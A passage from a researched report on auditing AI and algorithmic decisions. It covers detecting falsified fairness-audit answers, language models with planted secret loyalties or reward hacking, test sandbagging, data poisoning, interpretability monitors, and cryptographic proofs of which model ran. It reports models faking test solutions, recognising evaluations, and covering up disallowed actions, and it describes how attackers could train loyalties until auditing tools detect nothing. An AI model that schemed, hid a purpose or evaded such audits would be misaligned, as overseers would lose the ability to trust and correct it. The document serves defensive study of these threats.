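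To catch such changes, an auditor can include canaries, which are queries whose true answers the auditor already knows. Mr Smith's application could be one, because his letter shows that the bank refused him. If the bank has not updated its model since then but tells the auditor that the model approves him, the answer is false.

Suppose the bank changes m of the n answers, the audit contains k canaries, and q is the probability that the bank fails to recognise a given canary. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of catching the bank as

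1 − (1 − q · m/n)^k

Each canary has a chance of m/n of being among the changed answers, and the factor q allows for canaries that the bank recognises and leaves alone. If the bank changes ten of 400 answers and q is 0.8, the auditor has a 2% chance of detecting the changes with one canary and a 33% chance with 20. A 95% chance would require about 149 canaries. If the bank changes only two answers, the chance with 20 canaries is 8%.

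The value of q depends on where the canaries come from. The bank has records of everyone it has judged, so it could easily pick Smith out of a batch of invented applicants. It would have more trouble if the whole batch were past customers and it did not know which of them had shown their letters to the auditor.

Godinot and colleagues also suggest crowdsourcing the answers to canaries. For a task such as recognising hate speech, people can give the correct answers, but these may differ from the audited model's real answers. An honest provider whose model is wrong in 5% of cases would fail at least one of 20 such canaries 64% of the time, so the auditor would have to tolerate a few mismatches.

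### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Finding more canaries is often impractical, so Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that pushes a dishonest provider to change more answers. The auditor and the provider first agree on a large pool of cases. The provider runs its model on the whole pool, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes the table without revealing it. The auditor then draws a random sample from the pool and reads only those answers through private information retrieval, which keeps the provider from learning which ones were read.

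Suppose the table contains the answers 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the fourth. The auditor encrypts the list 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends it to the provider. The provider multiplies each answer by the encrypted number in the same position and adds up the results. This kind of encryption allows it to do so without decrypting anything. The sum is an encrypted 1, which only the auditor can read. The provider cannot tell from the request which answer the auditor wanted.

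The commitment prevents the provider from changing the table once the retrieval has begun. The auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which should make companies that want to protect their models more willing to accept the protocol. Each retrieval took about a millisecond with a table of 128 kibibytes, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers.

However, the provider sees the whole pool and can put false answers in the table before committing to it, so the auditor still needs canaries to connect the table with the decisions that customers receive. Requiring the provider to run its model directly on encrypted applications would prevent it from tailoring its answers to a known pool, but Godinot and colleagues consider that too slow and restrictive for now.

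### How much the hiding helps

Suppose an auditor tests a bank on 4,000 applications, half from each of two groups. The bank's true gap is 0.15, the tolerance is 0.10, q is 0.8 and there are 20 canaries. In an ordinary audit, the bank changes 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 answers and is certain to meet the tolerance. The changed answers are 2.5% of the total, so the auditor detects the tampering through the canaries about 33% of the time.

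In the hidden audit, the auditor draws the 4,000 applications from a pool of 20,000 with equal groups. If the bank lowered the gap in the pool to exactly 0.10, the gap in the sample would come out above 0.10 about half the time, and the bank would fail. To pass more reliably, it needs a safety margin. Godinot and colleagues prove that a margin of

√(2 · ln(4/δ) / s)

is enough, where δ is the chance of failure that the bank accepts and s is the size of the smaller group in the sample. If the bank wants a 95% chance of passing, δ is 0.05 and the margin is about 0.066. It therefore changes (0.05 + 0.066) × 10,000, or about 1,162 answers, and lowers the gap in the pool to 0.034. That is 5.8% of the answers, which raises the chance of detection to about 61%.

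This theorem shows that 1,162 changes are enough for the bank, but fewer may also be enough. A refinement in the same paper accounts for the limited size of the pool and reduces the number to 1,093. Using the ordinary normal approximation, the bank could manage with far fewer. If approval rates are near one half, a margin of about 0.023 already gives a 95% chance.

| Audit and the bank's aim | Answers changed | Share of answers | Chance of detection |
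|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, certain to meet the tolerance | 100 of 4,000 | 2.5% | 33% |
| Hidden, 95% chance, by the theorem | 1,162 of 20,000 | 5.8% | 61% |
| Hidden, 95% chance, by the normal approximation | about 730 of 20,000 | 3.7% | 45% |
| Hidden, even odds | 500 of 20,000 | 2.5% | 33% |

The gain in detection comes entirely from the safety margin. A bank that accepts a 50% chance of passing changes the same fraction of answers as in the ordinary audit, so the canaries are no more likely to catch it. Enlarging the pool does not by itself improve detection. With a pool of 40,000, the bank would have to change twice as many answers, but the same share of the total.

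Still, the even-odds bank now risks failing the fairness test. In an ordinary audit, a dishonest bank can see the sample and adjust the gap to exactly 0.10, but in a hidden audit it can fail by chance, just as an honest bank can. Counting both risks, its best chance of passing without being caught falls from 67% to about 52% under the normal approximation. This is a real improvement, but the auditor's odds with 20 canaries are still poor.

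### Experiments, and the problem of small groups

Godinot and colleagues calculated detection rates for models trained on three datasets: the Taiwanese credit card data, COMPAS, and HateDay, a collection of tweets used to train hate speech detectors. The provider tried to hide half of its gap, and in the hidden audit it aimed for an 80% chance of passing. The table shows five of the seven settings, with 50 canaries.

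| Setting | True gap | Smaller group's share of the pool | Detection, ordinary | Detection, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 34% | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 19% | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 0.028 | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, marital status | 0.009 | 46% | 8% | 15% |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Where detection rates were low, hiding the sample roughly doubled them, largely because of an assumption about the provider. In all seven settings, the theorem's safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so the provider could not reach the margin even by removing the entire gap. Godinot and colleagues therefore assumed that the provider would remove the entire gap, which requires changing about twice the share of answers that removing half of it does. On COMPAS, where the gaps were large, a provider could probably get its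 80% chance by changing fewer answers, so the real improvement there would be smaller.

The method nearly failed on HateDay, where the provider had to change only seven of 18,225 answers in the ordinary audit and 26 of 36,450 in the hidden one. This was partly because the gap between the groups was tiny and partly because the groups were unequal in size. The credit card model's gap by marital status was almost as small, but detection was about five times as likely because its two groups were nearly equal in size.

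Godinot and colleagues recommend a large pool with enough people from each group, and a sample that avoids severe imbalance. An auditor could also put all the canaries in the smaller group, where a provider can falsify the result by changing the fewest answers. In the ordinary HateDay audit, this would raise the chance of detection from 1.5% to about 17%. A provider that expected this could change answers in the larger group instead, but would have to change many more.

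The protocol also works for equal opportunity, which in lending compares approval rates only among people who would have repaid. This measure is even easier to falsify because these groups are smaller than the full groups, so hiding an excess of the same size takes fewer changes.

### Checking answers against known outcomes

An auditor without canaries may have records of what happened to people, such as who repaid a loan. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study an auditor who treats the provider as dishonest if the share of its answers that disagree with such records exceeds a limit.

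They prove that this can't work if the provider knows the auditor's data and limit. The provider can then work out a set of answers that looks both fair and accurate enough, if one exists. An auditor who relies on a public dataset is therefore easy to fool.

Secret data help the auditor only if outcomes differ between the groups. If 60% of group A repaid and 45% of group B did, answers that approve both groups at the same rate must disagree with the records more often, which may look suspicious. If both groups repaid at the same rate, equal approvals look natural. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues calculate the chance of detection assuming that every model within the auditor's limit on disagreement is equally likely. The chance is zero when the auditor's records show no gap between the groups, and reaches 100% when equalising the approval rates would use up the whole limit.

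If a provider had honestly equalised its approval rates, its answers would differ from the records in the same way as a dishonest provider's. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that an honest provider's model always stays within the limit. A real auditor would have to consider whether the provider had given up some accuracy for fairness.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the idea on predictions of who was employed, using US census data from Minnesota, and on photographs of celebrities. To falsify the answers, they adapted four methods that developers use to make models fairer. Falsifying answers and making a model fairer are mathematically the same task, since both equalise the groups while changing as few answers as possible. The falsified answers could conceal differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, which in most cases was all of the model's unfairness.

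The researchers then set the auditor's limit at the error rate of the best model they could train, and increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000. When the task was to recognise whether a celebrity was smiling, the difference that a provider could conceal shrank to zero. In the other three settings, a provider could still conceal some difference even with 5,000 queries.

Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models make similar, small numbers of errors and extra errors stand out. Loan repayment is much harder to predict. The credit card models in the previous experiments were wrong about 18% of the time, so an auditor would struggle to notice a bank that had changed 2.5% of its answers. Also, if the limit is set at the best model's error rate, an honest provider with a slightly worse model would exceed it and could be mistaken for a dishonest one.

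### Changing the model after the audit

A provider could also answer every query truthfully and replace the model after the audit. The auditor can repeat the old queries later, so a careful provider would choose a new model that gives the same answers to them. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate of the gap would stay accurate after any such replacement. They assume that the auditor knows what type of model the provider uses, such as a weighted sum of the inputs, and that the replacement is of the same type.

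This guarantee can require far more queries than an ordinary estimate. In one of the paper's examples, the bank always refuses group B, but its model could accept or refuse any combination of the possible records in group A. If group A has 10,000 possible records, an auditor can estimate the gap to within 0.25 with 90% confidence by testing 24 of them at random. A manipulation-proof estimate of the same accuracy takes at least 5,000 queries, because the bank could later reverse its answer on every untested record.

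With simpler types of model, the auditor can use fewer queries by choosing them well. The best method that makes no random choices always picks the query whose least helpful answer narrows the possibilities most. Yan and Zhang show that even approximating the calculation this requires is intractable, under a standard assumption in computer science.

They therefore offer a practical alternative. The method searches for two models that both fit the answers expected so far but have very different gaps, then adds queries that would rule out at least one of them. It stops when no such pair remains. In their tests, it left less room for manipulation than random sampling with the same number of queries.

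Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that this advantage disappears if the provider's model is flexible enough. A gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Suppose an auditor tests 20% of each group and the provider's type of model can fit any pattern of answers. The provider can then switch to models whose gaps span a range of 2 − (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.6. Choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help, because the answers about some people don't restrict the answers about others. An auditor who doesn't know the type of model is in the same position.

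The 2024 paper also tested four common types of model, from linear formulas to collections of decision trees, with 500 combinations of settings. The auditor queried 10% of each dataset. On Adult Income and a dataset of student grades, the most flexible tree models left almost the full range of 2 open. Linear models left very little of that range open on Adult Income and COMPAS, but even they were hard to audit on the student data, which had only 395 records. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

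These ranges describe the worst case. A bank would rarely want a model that approved everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so its real replacement would probably be less extreme, but the auditor can't guarantee this from the answers. Requiring the bank to commit to one model, or to keep dated versions of it, addresses the problem more directly than better queries can.

### What access to the model's internal values adds

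*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much an auditor gains from deeper access, more queries and more computing power. In its test of manipulation, the provider answers a query about one person with the model's real response for a similar person who got the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The auditor trains a neural network on about 1,050 small classifiers to recognise swapped responses, then applies the network to classifiers that were not in its training set.

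An auditor score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect. When the auditor saw only the decisions, its score stayed at about 0.50, whether it had one query per classifier or 1,400, and however large its network was. A yes or no alone doesn't show whose record produced it. Seeing the classifier's raw score raised the auditor's average score by 0.08, and seeing the classifier's last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, closest to the input, added 0.05. More queries helped only when the auditor could see more than the decisions, and going beyond about 100 per classifier helped little.

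When the auditor instead had to estimate a demographic parity gap from honest answers, deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's network was reasonably large. An auditor can therefore measure unfairness quite well from decisions alone, as long as those decisions are genuine. For checking whether they are genuine, the study supports Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is not enough.

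The experiment was much simpler than a real audit. The classifiers took five inputs and used artificial data, and the auditor could learn from a thousand similar classifiers with known swaps, which a bank's auditor would not have. But the experiment included no canaries, which could have exposed some of the swaps from the decisions alone.

A provider might also forge the internal values. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a yes to a no, because the values must be consistent across many layers. To be sure the values were genuine, the auditor would need proof that they came from the model used on customers. A zero-knowledge proof could provide this, since it shows that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about its inputs.

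## Testing language models for a hidden purpose

An auditor measuring a demographic parity gap knows in advance what to count, but one who suspects that a language model secretly favours a company, government or politician may not know which one it favours, how, or in what kind of conversation. The auditor may therefore never ask the question that would reveal the favouritism, even if every answer comes from the model that customers use.

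Researchers call such a hidden disposition a secret loyalty, and the party it favours the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* contrasts it with open favouritism, such as a directive in a provider's published rules for its model. Market pressure and public scrutiny may deal with open favouritism, but they can't deal with a loyalty that outsiders don't know about.

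### Loyalties and fixed triggers

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two ways secret loyalties can vary. A loyalty may be active only when a set trigger appears, or in any situation the model identifies as relevant. The model may also either perform one fixed action or select its own actions to help the principal. The table gives invented examples for a model that helps a city choose suppliers.

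| | Fixed action | Action chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow activation | Ranks one supplier first if a bid contains a code word | If a bid contains the code word, finds the most convincing case for that supplier |
| Broad activation | Adds five points to the supplier's score in every comparison | Looks for ways to help the supplier in any task, from drafting tender rules to summarising complaints |

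A model that always puts the supplier first when it sees a code word has an ordinary backdoor. The backdoor may stay hidden for years, but anyone who finds the code word can demonstrate it. If a model instead has a broad loyalty and can choose how to act on it, an auditor has many more chances to see the loyalty at work, though each act may look like a reasonable judgement. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* adds that a model that subtly favours someone is very different from one that reasons strategically about how to advance that party's interests.

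### Blind auditing exercises

In a blind auditing exercise, one group trains a model to have a hidden purpose, and investigators try to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. The purpose behind all of them was reward hacking, or getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of investigators discovered it.

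*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly did not work under realistic conditions. Tools for reading the model's internal activity did help. But according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they worked by letting auditors trace the strange behaviour back to the training data that had caused it. An outside auditor may not get that data, so the 2025 result is better evidence for what a developer can find in its own model than for what a regulator can find in someone else's.

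Taylor and colleagues ran another exercise in 2025, on models that deliberately did badly in tests of their abilities. Investigators with black-box access could not reliably tell which models were doing this.

Exercises with human investigators are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't take part again. Researchers have therefore started to use AI agents instead.

### AuditBench

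AuditBench is a set of 56 language models, which Sheshadri and colleagues made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four models. With one behaviour, the model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. With another, it gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and responds normally to everyone else. Asking a model about its planted behaviour does not readily reveal it.

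The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It questioned each model, then submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

Three of the tools let the investigator force the first words of a model's reply, make the model write the user's next message, or give it plain text to continue outside the chat format. These tools made no difference when the investigator had to write its own prompts, but they helped a lot when a second AI model supplied many varied prompts.

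| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three tools, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Forced first words, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Shifting internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

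The model that favoured Anthropic researchers shows how the better tools work. The agent rarely identified the favouritism through ordinary chat, and no tool for reading the model's internal activity helped. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the versions with weaker training against confessing.

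The honesty tool did harm because the altered models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, and the agent followed them as leads. In a real audit, a false confession could seriously damage an honest provider.

White-box tools helped only with the easier models. On the easiest group, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. One white-box tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable topics. With it, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1 of 16, but with two of the black-box tools it found the same bias 15 times.

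These results seem to partly contradict Casper and colleagues' argument that auditors need more than black-box access. The best black-box tools still need control over the exact text that enters the model, which a provider's public chat page may not allow. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to use the evidence it had. For instance, when the tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, the agent asked general coding questions and missed that the model was faking solutions to tests.

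The 58% success rate also overstates what an auditor could prove. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and it had ten guesses at what the behaviour was. AuditBench contains no models without a planted behaviour, so it can't measure how often the agent would report one that isn't there.

### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger studied a much narrower behaviour. They trained three open-weight Qwen 2.5 models (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) to encourage users with extreme views to commit acts such as political violence or sabotage if this would benefit a particular politician. Each model did this in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't, and at most 1% of conversations in which a different politician would benefit. In everyday conversations, the models behaved almost exactly like the originals.

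The researchers then audited the models with five black-box techniques, including asking direct questions and forcing the first words of the model's response. They collected 30 responses per technique from each model at each of five levels of auditor knowledge.

| What the auditor knows | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
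| The condition that activates the loyalty, but not the politician | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 0–17%, depending on the model and technique |
| Both | A check of a known suspicion, which the researchers report separately |

The first three rows cover 1,350 responses from the three models, with no detections, though these came from only ten different prompts per technique at each level. Knowing only the condition did not help, presumably because an auditor who doesn't know which politician benefits can't pose convincingly as the right kind of extremist. At the fourth level, direct questions to the 7-billion-parameter model had the highest detection rate, 17%.

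Petri, which holds whole conversations with the model, did no better at the first three levels. Even with both facts, it brought out the loyalty in only 40% to 50% of its 20 conversations with each model. The smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so a loyal answer to an extreme prompt is weak evidence by itself.

An auditor who suspects that a model is loyal to a particular politician can compare the results for that politician with those for others, which gives much better evidence than one alarming answer. When Lamerton and Roger ran the five techniques on the 7-billion model with both facts known, they detected loyalty to the real principal in 18% of responses, and apparent loyalty to four other politicians in 4% to 8%.

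Repeating the test for every possible suspect would take 100,000 conversations if there were 50 politicians, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair. A model that only approves or refuses loans would be easier to check for a simple loyalty. The auditor could insert each of 200 employers into 50 applications and see whether any employer raises the approval rate, which would take 10,000 short queries. This would find a general preference for one company's staff, but not one that also depended on an unknown second condition.

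### Inspecting the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They mixed the conversations that taught the loyalty into ordinary ones in three proportions and drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5.

| Share of planted conversations | Rated 5 | Planted, among those rated 5 |
|---|---|---|
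| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The samples would have contained about 12, 6 and 3 planted conversations, so between a third and a half of them received the top rating. Two ordinary conversations in each sample also received it, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. The counts are very small, but the method required no knowledge of the politician or the condition, and black-box audits done with equally little knowledge found nothing.

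The false alarms matter more when planted examples are rare. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If a million conversations contained 250 planted ones and the same rates held, about 100 planted conversations and 20,000 ordinary ones would get the top rating. A reviewer would have to read about 200 flagged conversations to find each planted one, which would be tedious but feasible for a developer.

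These planted conversations openly encouraged violence, so they looked alarming on their own, but subtler ones would be harder to spot. Conversations that taught a model to be slightly kinder to one bank's customers would look like ordinary customer service. Lamerton and Roger also cite recent work suggesting that an attacker could pass on a trait through data that look entirely innocent, which would evade this kind of inspection altogether. The inspection also works only if the auditor gets the data the provider actually used.

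### Reading a model's internal activity

White-box methods examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and producing its answer. The simplest is a probe, which calculates a weighted sum of these numbers. An investigator chooses the weights so that the sum is high when the model is in one known state, such as carrying out a planted instruction, and low when it is in another. Lamerton and Roger cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which simple probes detected models with planted triggers, but they add that nobody knows whether this would work on models trained to resist detection. They tested no white-box methods themselves, and AuditBench did not include probes, so neither study provides a hit rate or false-alarm rate for probes used to detect a secret loyalty.

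A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, translates activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two further copies of the model. One copy turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the recovery more accurate. The researchers measure accuracy as

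1 − (error of the recovered numbers) / (error from always guessing the average)

where both errors are average squared distances. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the tool's error is 3, the accuracy is 0.7. The finished tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well on this measure without being true, so the researchers also tested the descriptions in other ways. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the tool's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted the edited description back into numbers and used them to alter the model's activity. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match. The descriptions therefore captured something that influenced the output, but they also contained invented details, such as a quotation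 about a white jacket that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong.

Anthropic tested the tool on the model from the 2025 exercise, with an AI agent as the auditor. Using the tool but not the training data, the agent found the hidden purpose 12% to 15% of the time. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is progress, because the earlier successes depended on finding the training data, but the agent still usually failed. Repeating the audit could help. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, 20 attempts would have a 94% chance of finding the purpose at least once, though the auditor would still have to work out which answers were correct.

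The tool can also help check whether an audit is realistic. This matters because a loyal model that recognised an audit could behave well until it was over. In tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the tool's descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never said so. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%. Nobody can directly observe what a model "suspects", but the measured rate fell when researchers made the tests more realistic, which is some evidence that the tool measures something real.

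Descriptions like these take too much computation to produce for every word that a model processes, but Anthropic does use translations of internal activity in monitors of its deployed models. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, judged them not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Lindsey explained that the company is investing in them because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so an examiner learns less from their written reasoning, which was already incomplete. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

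### Who has the advantage

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes the most alarming possibility, that someone plants loyalties in advanced AI systems and uses the systems to seize power. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to treat hidden changes to AI models as a national security problem. They list four kinds of defence, all of which they consider seriously underdeveloped: securing the systems used to train models, checking the data, auditing the model, and monitoring it in use.

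They are less worried about some forms of tampering. They think standard tests can catch a model with a consistent political slant fairly easily, and they believed that models at the time lacked the abilities needed to scheme for an attacker without any trigger. The second point is less reassuring now, because Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have since attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Nobody had trained them to serve an outside party, but these are some of the skills that a scheming model would need.

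*AIs with Secret Loyalties* is more optimistic about detection because a loyalty has to favour someone in particular, whereas an accidental fault could be almost anything. An auditor looking for a loyalty can therefore list the parties with the motive and means to plant one, and test whether the model favours each over similar parties. Lamerton and Roger's comparison of five politicians shows on a small scale that this can work.

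Attackers also have to make the loyalty work as intended. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a trained loyalty may misgeneralise, meaning it spreads into behaviour the attacker did not want. The article cites an experiment in which models trained only on insecure code began to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans. A loyalty that spread in this way would be easy to notice.

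The results from May 2026 support this argument only in part. A cruder version of the 7-billion-parameter model favoured the wrong politician in 19 of 100 test conversations, but the main versions did so at most once in 100, so a careful attacker can prevent much of the spillover. However, the same model needed tens of thousands of training examples to learn the loyalty, compared with fewer than 1,000 to learn a fixed trigger phrase, so anyone who inspects the data has more to find.

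Defenders who control the training process and can read the training data probably have the advantage for now. An outside auditor who can only query the model, and has no suspicion of whom it might secretly serve, is at a clear disadvantage in detecting a narrow loyalty.

### Planted purposes and capable adversaries

All of these experiments used purposes that researchers had planted, and one planted by a skilled attacker would probably be harder to find. In AuditBench, average success across the tools fell from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. The behaviours were the same in both groups, and the difference came from how the researchers had planted them and trained the models to hide them. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that developers who test a tool on only one kind of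 model may trust it too much.

The hidden purpose may also be unusually easy to find in these models' internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that a short, narrow round of extra training changes a small and recognisable part of a model's activity. If an attacker introduced a loyalty gradually during the main training, it might not leave such a concentrated trace. An attacker could also run the published auditing tools on the model before releasing it and keep training it until the tools detected nothing.

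Some features of the experiments made the auditors' job harder than it would be in practice. The AuditBench agent ran on a small model with a limited budget, while a government auditor could use a stronger one for weeks. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained into their models was harmful but fragile. It appeared much less reliably in Petri's conversations than in their own test set, and it almost never appeared in those conversations when the models were trained on more diluted data. Lamerton and Roger think a well-funded attacker could make the loyalty more dependable, but this would also make it appear more often when an auditor happened to test the right situation.

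## Proving which model ran and how it was made

An auditor who has tested a model for a hidden purpose still needs to know that customers get that same model. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) proposed that institutions design their systems so that they can prove this, an aim it calls procedural regularity. Under this standard, a bank or agency must record its decision rule before it knows whom the rule will affect, apply the same rule to everyone, and be able to reproduce each decision from the rule and the person's data. If the rule uses random numbers, no interested party may control them.

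Kroll and colleagues point out that publishing a program's source code doesn't show that an institution used that program for a particular decision. Institutions also have some good reasons for secrecy. A tax authority, for instance, doesn't want evaders to learn which signs of evasion it looks for. Cryptography lets an institution keep its rule secret and still prove that it followed the rule.

The first tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The bank puts its model file and a long random number, called the opening key, through a function that returns a short value, and publishes that value. Nobody can work out the model from the value, and the bank can't find a different file and key that produce the same one. The random number matters most for small items such as loan applications. Without it, someone could work out what Mr Smith's application says by computing the value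 for every plausible application until one matched his.

The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof. If the bank has committed to its rule, Smith's data and the decision, it can prove, without revealing the rule, that applying the rule to the data gives the decision.

### One loan decision

In January the bank commits to its whole decision program, including the model, the threshold of 0.5 and the code that turns a form into numbers. It publishes the resulting value somewhere that gives it a reliable date, and Kroll and colleagues suggest a newspaper or the US government's official journal. An auditor then tests the program and names the value in a public report. The bank attaches a proof to each answer it gives the auditor, showing that the committed program produced it, so the bank can't change ten answers out of 400 to hide a gap.

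Smith applies in March. The bank commits to his record and gives him the opening key, so he can confirm that the record contains his real income. The program returns 0.43, and the bank refuses him. It sends the refusal with a proof that the committed program produced this result from the committed record. Smith checks the proof with software, perhaps from a consumer organisation, that can detect several kinds of substitution.

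| Check | Substitution it exposes |
|---|---|
| The program's value dates from before Smith applied | A model that the bank edited or picked after seeing his application |
| The audit report names the same value | One model for the auditor and another for customers |
| Other applicants received the same value | A special model for Smith |
| The key opens the commitment to Smith's true record | A changed income or loan amount |
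| The proof is valid for that program, record and verdict | A changed threshold or an overwritten score |

The date alone is not enough, because the bank could commit to several programs in January and use whichever one refused Smith. Comparing Smith's commitment value with the one in the audit report and the ones other applicants received would reveal this.

A bank can also commit to a meaningless file or later claim to have lost the key. An observer would then know that the bank had misbehaved, but not how. Kroll and colleagues compare this to destroying evidence, where a court may assume the worst about what was destroyed. Requiring a proof with every decision exposes the problem sooner, because the bank can't produce one unless it has committed to a working program.

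### How a proof checks a computation

A neural network mostly multiplies numbers and adds up the results. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the sumcheck protocol, which most provers for large models use to verify such sums without adding up all the terms.

Suppose a bank has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 4 and claims that they add up to 14. The numbers are the values of the formula 3 − a + 2b when a and b are each 0 or 1. The bank adds the formula at b = 0 to the formula at b = 1 and sends the result, 8 − 2a. The checker confirms that a = 0 and a = 1 give 8 + 6 = 14. It then picks a random value for a, say 5, at which 8 − 2a is −2.

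With a = 5, the original formula becomes 2b − 2, and the bank sends this next. It gives −2 at b = 0 and 0 at b = 1, which add up to −2, as they should. The checker picks a random b, say 7, and has the bank open its commitment at a = 5 and b = 7. The commitment and the bank's last formula both give 12, so the checker accepts the total.

A bank that claimed 15 would have to start with a false expression, such as 8 − a. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false expression will almost certainly give the wrong value when a is chosen at random from an enormous range. The bank must then defend a second false claim, which the final opening exposes. Doubling the number of terms adds only one round, so 30 rounds are enough for about a billion terms.

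For steps in a network that are not sums, the bank proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance. In practice, the bank derives the "random" picks from a hash of its earlier messages, and it can't control the hash's value. This lets it produce the whole proof alone and send it to Smith as a file.

A proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce. Xia and colleagues explain that AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits, and that the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the network.

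### The largest models proved so far

Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). DeepProve can prove a whole reply, but its results are for much smaller models. With GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, it proved up to 174 tokens a minute.

Two systems published in November 2026 handle much larger models. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of Qwen2.5-32B. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which the company built with academic and industry partners and tested on Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for any one token.

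| System | Parameters | Tokens | Proving time on one GPU | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 seconds | under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 1,024 | about 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | Yes |

The systems ran on different graphics processors (GPUs), so the times are only roughly comparable. FlashProve's 9 seconds is an average per request. A full batch of 24 requests takes nearly four minutes, which is acceptable for a refusal letter but too slow for a conversation. *NanoZK* (2026) reduces the wait by proving each layer of a model separately, so that many machines can work at once.

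Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so proving a million loan decisions of that length would cost $64,000. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of about 72 times per GPU, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A one-time commitment to the model takes another 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Such overheads would be prohibitive for a popular chatbot but are small next to the other costs of a loan. A scoring formula with a few dozen inputs also needs far less computation than any of these models.

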